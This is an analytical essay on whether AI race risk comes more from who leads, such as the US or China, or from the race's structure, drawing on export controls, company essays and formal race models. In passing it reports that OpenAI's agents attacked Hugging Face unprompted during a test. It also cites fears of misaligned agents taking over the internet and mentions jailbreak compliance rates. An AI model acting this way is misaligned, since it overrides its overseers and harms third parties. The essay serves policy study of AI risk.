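# Whether the greatest risk from AI competition lies in who leads it or in how it is structured

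## What the two claims say and how they can be compared

A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and so are the two countries' governments. Many people who follow this competition think it is dangerous, but they disagree about why. The identity claim is that the risk from AI competition depends mainly on which company or state leads, and its supporters fear that the wrong one will. The structure claim is that the risk depends mainly on the rules, incentives and means of cooperation under which the competitors act. People who hold this view expect that almost any leader would take similar risks, with rivals close behind and nothing to make any of them slow down.

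A government that accepts the identity claim will try to keep its own developers ahead with money, chips and export controls, while one that accepts the structure claim will focus on safety law at home and agreements with its rival. Few governments can do all of this at once, and some of these measures conflict.

### Who competes, and how far apart they are

The frontier is the capability of the most advanced AI systems at a given time. Frontier AI means the systems at or near it, which are large models that write, program, solve scientific problems and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Training and running them takes compute, meaning specialised chips and computing time. American-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips from Chinese developers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian argues that the supply of such chips and memory is what holds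 those developers back, and that China's plentiful electricity cannot make up for the shortage.

The American companies at or near the frontier in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their main Chinese rivals are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

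Measuring the lead in months, unlike index points, shows how long the second competitor would need to catch up. On 1 May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked level with American models only two months old. There is good reason to prefer CAISI's figure, because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it had any results and some of them were not public.

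CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own index, found a similar gap. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In July, CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of six months.

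News coverage has varied more than these figures. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to its win over the best American models in one kind of coding test. A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had slipped from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Six to eight months is a fair estimate of the American lead in the middle of 2026, though CAISI's May comparison covered only publicly released models.

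### Three harms

Most of the worry about AI competition concerns three outcomes. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can correct the systems. The second is war between great powers. This need not involve AI weapons, since a state might attack because it fears that a rival's AI will soon leave it defenceless. The third is concentration of power, in which a company, a government or a small group inside either gains and keeps a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else or dictate terms to them.

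How plausible each claim is depends on which of these harms is meant. The identity claim clearly has some basis for concentrated power, because what people do with unchecked power depends a good deal on who they are. It has less for loss of control. A system that its makers cannot correct is dangerous whoever made it, and much of the risk then depends on whether competition left them time to find the fault. A claim about "the greatest risk" that doesn't specify the harm may be right about one and wrong about another.

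### Strong and weak forms

Each claim has a strong form, in which only the factor it emphasizes matters, and a weak form, in which both factors matter but that one matters more.

The strong identity claim is that, for a given leader, the risk is the same with or without rules. The weak identity claim is that rules make some difference, but who leads makes a larger one. The strong structure claim is that, under given rules and incentives, the risk is the same whichever competitor leads. The weak structure claim is that the leader makes some difference, but the rules and incentives make a larger one.

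One good counterexample is enough to disprove the strong form of either claim. The strong identity claim is false if even one trustworthy leader would be safer with rules than without them. The strong structure claim is false if even one reckless leader would be more dangerous than a careful one under the same rules. Both counterexamples are easy to believe, so the weak forms are the ones worth arguing about. They are harder to settle because they require comparing how much the leader and the structure each affect the risk.

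The comparison also needs a clear line between identity and structure. Courts, elections and a free press look like part of a country's character when we compare the United States with China, but like rules when we look at the companies inside either country. A workable test is to imagine the competitors trading places, and to count whatever would move with them as identity and whatever would stay behind as structure. By that test, American courts are part of identity when the United States competes with China and part of structure when OpenAI competes with Anthropic.

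### Accident, misuse and structure

The word "structure" entered the discussion of AI risk largely through a short article, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the habit of sorting risks into accidents, in which a system behaves as nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to the careless engineer or the malicious user. They proposed a third perspective, which looks at the environment and incentives that made the last step likely.

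Their example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first treated it as an accident and blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but the next team would still have faced the same pressure.

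The technology also affects the environment. Some analysts fear that AI will let a state find and destroy an enemy's hidden missiles. If it does, even a state with purely defensive aims would have reason to strike early in a crisis, and war could begin without any AI system failing or falling into the wrong hands.

Someone who takes the accident or misuse perspective imagines a more careful or less malicious agent and expects less harm. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. That is very nearly the structure claim, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not measure how many situations fit this assumption. They also offered their perspective as a complement to the other two, which is a much weaker claim than saying structure matters most. The Uber case was not purely structural, since a different chief executive might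 have made it plain that the brake was to stay on, and the same market pressure would then have done less damage. Most real harms mix bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives, so counting how many fall into each category cannot settle the dispute.

### Three readings of "greater risk"

People who say that one factor is the greater risk may mean that it changes the risk more, that it is easier to change, or that it determines the other. Which factor is greater can depend on which of these they mean. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how this can happen.

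| Chance of catastrophe (invented) | Trusted leader | Distrusted leader | Difference the leader makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, no rules | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| First set, with rules | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| Second set, no rules | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Second set, with rules | 7% | 35% | 28 points |

In the first set, the weak structure claim is true because rules change the risk more than the choice of leader does. Rules lower the risk by 15 points under a trusted leader (from 20% to 5%) and by 18 under a distrusted one (from 30% to 12%), while replacing the distrusted leader with the trusted one lowers it by only 7 to 10. In the second set, the weak identity claim is true because rules lower the risk by 3 to 5 points and the better leader lowers it by 28 to 30. A plausible example of the second set is a world where the main danger is that the winner abuses its power, and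 the rules have little effect because nobody can check whether the parties follow them.

It is also possible that neither who leads nor how the competition is structured matters more. Suppose the risk is 40% with a distrusted leader and no rules, 10% with a trusted leader and no rules, 10% with a distrusted leader and rules, and 8% with both remedies. Either remedy then lowers the risk by 30 percentage points if the other is missing, but by only 2 if the other is already in place.

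The better policy also depends on how easily each factor can be changed. In the first set, where rules make the larger difference, suppose that a given effort could raise the chance of a trusted leader by 30 points or the chance of rules by 10. Working on the leader would lower the expected risk by 30% of 7 to 10 points, which is 2.1 to 3 points. Working on rules would lower it by 10% of 15 to 18 points, which is only 1.5 to 1.8. Rules would become the better target if the same effort could raise their chance by more than about 12 to 20 points, with the exact threshold depending on how likely each outcome was to begin with. So two people can agree on every figure in the table and still recommend opposite policies, because one thinks an agreement with China is achievable and the other doesn't.

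On the remaining reading, the greater factor is the one that determines the other. If, using the first set of figures, a trusted leader would bring in rules 60% of the time and a distrusted one 20% of the time, the risk is 11% under the trusted leader and 26.4% under the distrusted one. The leader now makes a difference of more than 15 points, compared with 7 to 10 in the table, because the choice of leader also affects whether there are rules. Rules could just as easily affect who leads, since a careful company may lose ground to hastier ones without them. If a trusted competitor ends up in front 30% of the time without rules and 60% of the time with them, bringing in rules lowers the risk from 27% to 7.8%. This drop of about 19 points is larger than the effect of rules in either column of the table.

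Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that the question of who leads comes first. Pacing means holding the growth of capability to the speed at which safety work can keep up. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can do this only within the limits of their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible. On this argument, the right side must be well ahead before it can change the structure of the competition by slowing down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. A few conversations are thin evidence, but they point to a real problem. If nobody says how large a lead is enough, any lead can be judged too small, and the rules it was supposed to make possible can always be postponed.

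## The case that it matters most who leads

Amodei's wish for a large lead rests on a longer argument that took its present form in two 2024 essays. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that AI systems might do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and he urged Washington to treat them as a matter of national security. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October, is mostly about medicine and prosperity, but in one passage he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips and keep rivals from getting them. The coalition would then win over other countries by using its military superiority and offering to share AI's benefits. The White House set a similar goal in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, arguing that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards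 and reap the economic and military benefits.

The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can give its leader a decisive advantage.
2. The leader will use that advantage according to its own values.
3. The candidates for leadership differ greatly in their values.
4. The leader can keep its lead by means already at hand.
5. A lead buys time to make AI safe.

Part of the argument can be wrong even if the rest is right. If nobody can hold on to a lead, who leads may matter a great deal and still be a poor basis for policy. If a lead does not give the leader more time for safety work, it may still prevent a rival from overpowering the leader, but it does not reduce the risk from the leader's own AI systems.

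Some of the people who make this argument would profit if governments acted on it. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI. Limits on chips and copying would hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September. The shares, which now trade publicly, rose about 8% on the news of his November sequel, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). This doesn't make the argument wrong, and companies that want to sell chips to China have the opposite interest, but it is a reason to check Anthropic's figures against other people's.

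### What a lead would be worth

Aschenbrenner argued that the leader in AI could gain a decisive advantage by automating AI research. In his view, once AI systems can do a researcher's job, their owner could run millions of copies day and night and fit about a decade of progress into a year. A competitor that began a few months behind would soon be years behind, first in AI and then in weapons. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army while suffering few losses, using technology he estimated was two or three decades ahead of Iraq's.

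Amodei calls such systems a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In ChinaTalk's interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he described it as ten million people, each with the ability of a Nobel Prize winner in any field, who could speed up a country's economy and science, control its drone swarms and analyse the intelligence it gathers.

A nearer example comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that describes one future in which America has a large lead in AI and another in which China is close behind. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break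 further into American infrastructure.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists a dozen areas in which a country could lead, including test scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and the ability to put AI to work in institutions, and one country need not lead in all of them. Bauschard argues that the gap that matters is one that changes what one side can do to the other. To know whether such a gap exists, we would have to ask whether the advantage works outside a test, is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will last beyond the next model release. Even with a better model, a country needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers to field drones.

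Mythos gave its owner a real advantage by these standards because it worked on real software, but the advantage may not last. 80,000 Hours' podcast *China's AI runs on American chips* predicts that China will have a model just as good within months. Six months is long enough to patch a lot of software or break into a lot of networks, but probably not long enough to overpower a nuclear-armed state.

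Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, raises a deeper objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that the countries that rose had spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies, whether or not they had invented it or dominated the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain. Ding credits its broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into many industries. In the late twentieth century Japan did very well in electronics, but the United States used computers across more of its economy. These changes took decades. If AI follows the same course, a lead of a few months in the best model matters much less than engineering schools and the habits of ordinary firms.

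China may be counting on something like this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts models a year or two behind America's but puts them into robots, drones and factories sooner. Ding's theory doesn't clearly favour China, though, and he has argued elsewhere that the country is worse at spreading new technology than its research record suggests.

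Anthropic concedes that faster adoption could give China advantages that outweigh its weaker models, but still ranks model capability first because capability drives adoption. Its supporters could add that the engines and computers in Ding's cases needed people who had learned to use them, whereas AI that can do engineering might supply the skills for its own adoption. That is possible, but nobody has yet seen it happen across an economy, and three historical cases support Ding's view. A decisive advantage is plausible if AI begins to improve itself very fast and the leader keeps the results to itself, but doubtful if the leader only has a better model for half a year.

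### Whether the leader's values decide the outcome

Rulers who want to repress a population have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that AI could remove this limit by automating the work. This is a strong reason to care about the leader's values, since a government that depends on fewer people can do more of what it wants.

It can do so only if its AI systems obey. Bauschard says Amodei contradicts himself here, because he warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when he turns to China, that the same systems will be obedient tools of the state. Amodei does allow for both outcomes in a passage that Bauschard quotes. He writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks (the risk that systems do not do what their makers intend), and that if they avoid those, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily.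 Both outcomes would be bad, but only the second has much to do with Chinese values, since an American system that nobody could correct wouldn't serve American values either.

It is also not entirely clear whether the company's values or the government's count. In mid-2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, reports emerged that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A careful company that leads may not keep control of what it has built, so in a contest between countries, the state's values are the ones that matter for most purposes.

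### How far the candidates differ

The strongest evidence that it matters who leads concerns repression. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities. It also points to the export of such tools to other autocracies.

Proponents also claim that American developers are safer than Chinese ones. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common technique for getting round safeguards was used, compared with 8% for American models. Those figures concern misuse and a model from 2025, and are little evidence about loss of control, where the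 American record is also poor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without anyone asking them to. The incident helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and he admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

Amodei's warnings about democracies make the gap look even smaller. His January 2026 essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, named four tools governments could use to oppress people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that plans strategy for a ruler. He wanted new laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to protect Americans from their own government's use of AI. If Americans need that protection, relying on their leaders' present values isn't safe.

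Those who think it matters most who leads reply that Americans can demand such laws, and courts and newspapers can help enforce them, while Chinese citizens have far weaker means of restraining their government. The difference lies more in the countries' institutions than in the character of their leaders, but a country's institutions are still part of its identity. This premise is sound for the risk of repression but much weaker for the risk of losing control of AI. How well these institutions could restrain a winner with a decisive advantage is a separate question, which bears on who holds power after a race.

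### Keeping the lead through control of chips

Under US export controls, a company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination must ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license, which BIS can refuse. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American designs, software or tools, so the US claims this power over many chips made abroad. The controls that BIS introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later are meant to stop China from buying or making advanced chips. Making them requires special machines, above all those that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which China cannot buy. With fewer chips, Chinese developers can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers.

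The controls have held down China's compute much more than the performance of its models. Anthropic cites an analysis that projected Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The leading American developers have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. On past trends, that alone should put the American developers about 13 months ahead, but the measured gap is only six or seven months.

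The Institute for Progress thinks distillation accounts for most of the difference. A developer distils a rival's model by collecting its answers in bulk and training its own model on them, and this may have reduced China's lag by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's article uses the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. It includes distillation, but also buying older training data cheaply, copying published techniques and stealing secrets. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them.

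Chinese companies have also obtained American chips despite the controls. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting chips was simpler, because the 2023 rule barred shipments to third countries "for an entity" based in China but did not say whether renting out the chips' computing time counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

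The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was an earlier attempt to control chips worldwide. It would have required licences almost everywhere and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration never enforced it, and on 16 November 2026 BIS formally withdrew it and released a narrower rule on remote access to chips.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The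 Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so their training runs would exceed the limit.

Companies can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between sites, because linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers chips already in place if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies, and it covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the end customer is, though American companies that report how the chips are used are exempt. Existing providers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote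 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes, so the rule will have little effect before mid-February 2027.

The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and that BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it the power to restrict such rentals. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited them.

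Enforcement also carries political risks. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American arms makers need. Beijing has also steered its companies away from the Nvidia H200 chips Trump was willing to sell them, to build up its own industry. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still cannot make enough of them.

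Anthropic's target is a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. ChinaTalk's article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draft at all. That estimate assumes perfect enforcement, yet it is close to the bottom of Anthropic's range. The compute gap may widen further, but present methods seem unlikely to deliver a lead of more than about a year soon, and two years looks optimistic.

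### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner argued that a leader ahead by a year or two could use some of that time for extra safety work, while one ahead by only a month or two would have no margin. In some formal models of races, the front-runner can likewise use its lead to be more cautious. Anthropic argues that with Chinese models close behind, companies would release products before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate.

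But the leader will use a lead to keep moving fast unless something makes them slow down. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". Both men used the lead as a reason to keep going. A longer lead might make them more relaxed, but the argument gives no reason why it should.

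A national lead is also of limited use to the country's own companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, reports his estimate that American frontier developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. A company that takes six months for safety work may therefore stay ahead of Moonshot but fall behind OpenAI or Google.

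The best evidence that a leader will give up some of its lead for safety is Anthropic's conduct. The company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks two weeks is a hopelessly small concession. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to set a good example, Anthropic induces others to race as well.

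Amodei calls the 14-day concession a small first step and wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. That is a sensible answer, but it means that a lead lets a company be cautious, while a law is needed to ensure that it is.

### The same argument in Beijing

Chinese officials and commentators make a similar argument with the countries reversed. They fear that the United States will control a technology everyone needs and use it to hold other countries back. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing issued in October 2023, opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could end up restricted to a few countries and companies.

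Amodei's September essay drew the same response. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the state newspaper China Daily wrote that the essay's purpose was partly "to blunt China's AI advance". The newspaper compared the American companies' plan to a club whose founders write the membership rules before they announce the guest list. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, accused Amodei of contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. The Russian state outlet Sputnik carried his remarks in English in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), its version of an article in the Chinese party newspaper Global Times.

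These statements generally end by asking for joint rules, and they do not openly call for Chinese supremacy. The side that is behind would likely ask for joint rules anyway, since they would stop the leader from pulling further away. State media are also poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Even so, a Chinese official could accept all five premises and put China in the place of the trusted leader. If both countries act on the argument, each one's effort to lead confirms the other's fears, even if one country is more trustworthy. Scholars of war call this pattern a security dilemma.

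### Wanting a lead and a slowdown at once

Amodei wants democracies to slow down while staying ahead. His September plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for legislation. He would pair domestic rules with chip controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

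Wanting a lead is consistent with planning to use it to slow down later. Slowing down may also reduce the lead less than expected. ChinaTalk's article argues that if American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also predicts that a US slowdown would slow China. Limiting the compute or methods that American companies may use would reduce their lead more, but ChinaTalk's author still doubts that they would lose it.

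These savings depend on China continuing to draft, which Amodei wants to stop. With drafting, the American lead is about seven months, and a six-month delay in releases shortens it only a little. Without drafting, the lead might be 13 or 14 months, but a six-month slowdown would probably shorten it by close to six, because China would be advancing on its own. Either way, the United States ends up roughly seven or eight months ahead. Blocking distillation and slowing down can both be worthwhile, but it would be a mistake to add their full benefits together.

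A bigger difficulty is that America would gain a larger lead only after the danger Amodei most wants to slow down for. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but he says America's lead is usually six to 12 months. In a passage that Sputnik quotes, he expects his measures against China to widen that lead significantly over the next three to five years. Yet he also fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Until the lead grows, a pause as long as the one he wants would require China to slow down too.

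Anthropic believes that China will engage more productively on safety if America is far ahead. That may be true of a rival that has given up hope of catching up. Bauschard suggests that Beijing might instead see a growing American lead as a reason to act before it lost the chance, perhaps against Taiwan. Amodei's two aims are reasonably compatible inside the United States, provided that a law binds every frontier company, but they fit badly between the two countries because he is asking China to accept a slowdown that would preserve the lead it fears.

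## Why a race can lower safety whoever takes part

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants an AI disaster, but each has reasons to keep developing AI as long as the other does. Economists and political scientists study situations like this with formal models of a race, meaning a competition in which each competitor's best move, given what the others do, is to go faster. In most of these models every competitor has the same values, so if the race ends badly, the winner's character can't be the reason.

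### A race between like-minded teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, 2013; *AI & Society*, 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a given level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A disaster harms all the teams equally.

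Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team wins safely, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also the largest risk of disaster a team would accept to win itself rather than let a perfectly safe rival win. A team with an enmity of 0.4, for example, would accept a risk of up to 40%.

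### How much safety the leader can keep

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the strongest is ahead of the second by D. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team: the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success. Or the second team can overtake. Since it starts D behind, it must cut its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it a payoff of about s − D. Overtaking is the better choice when

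s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The second team therefore holds back only while the leader's safety is at most D/e. A leader that kept more safety would lose the race, and one that kept less would run a needless risk. It keeps D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach it as a limiting case of a more general model. For a lead of 0.2, it gives these results:

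| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Second team's payoff, whether it holds back or overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

In the middle row, if the leader tried to keep a safety of 0.7, the second team could win with just under 0.5, which is better for it than the 0.42 it would get by holding back. The leader would then lower its own safety to get back in front, the second team would respond, and so on until the leader's safety fell to 0.5. At that point neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

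The leader still wins, as it would have if both teams had kept every precaution, but it now has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. That halves the expected payoff for both teams, from 1 to 0.5 for the leader and from 0.6 to 0.3 for the second team. This is good support for the structure claim, because the race creates that risk even though both teams dislike disaster.

### More competitors and more information

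Adding teams usually raises the risk because it tends to narrow the gap between the best two. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at 0. A wider range makes capability matter more compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams, enmity and width of range | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
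|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, range 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, range 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, range 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5, range 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When every team's capability is public, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk about as much as removing three of them. The risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capabilities. Such ignorance was plausible in 2013, when researchers had little idea how hard advanced AI would be to build or which route would lead to it. Developers now know much more about where they stand, since outside testers soon rank each new model.

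Revealing teams' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is likely to have taken risks only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. Public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when enmity is high and the range of capabilities is wide, but less dangerous when enmity is low and the range is narrow. When capabilities are private, adding teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it. With an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five, because the best of five is less likely to be weak.

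In newer economic models, too, more competitors tend to mean more risk. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more companies enter. A company may even keep racing when it expects advanced AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt it even if it dropped out, and staying in gives it a chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition makes companies deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so.

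Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race might shorten AI development. In the scenario, three identical companies go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. They take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1%, under a common limit on the share of compute used for capability research, set to serve their joint interests. The companies race partly because the first to arrive wins a commercial prize, and partly because each bears only some of the danger its speed creates. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

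The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies in the model would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore estimates how much a common limit would slow companies that are racing, but it is not evidence that real companies race.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, even though this would leave them all level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tie is the worst case, with no safety at all, because a tied team can win everything by cutting a little safety. A company that shares all its findings can't get ahead by working faster, so a tie doesn't create the same danger.

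### How much luck is involved

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the state with the lower score some chance of winning. That chance depends on the race's decisiveness, which is how much a small advantage improves the odds. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10, and more than 99% if it is 50.

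More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because competitors are tempted to cut corners only if doing so is likely to help them win. The race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as physicists learned more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were much firmer, and the United States and Britain could see that more effort would bring a bomb sooner. American spending rose steeply. In 1945 the United States tested the first bomb although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

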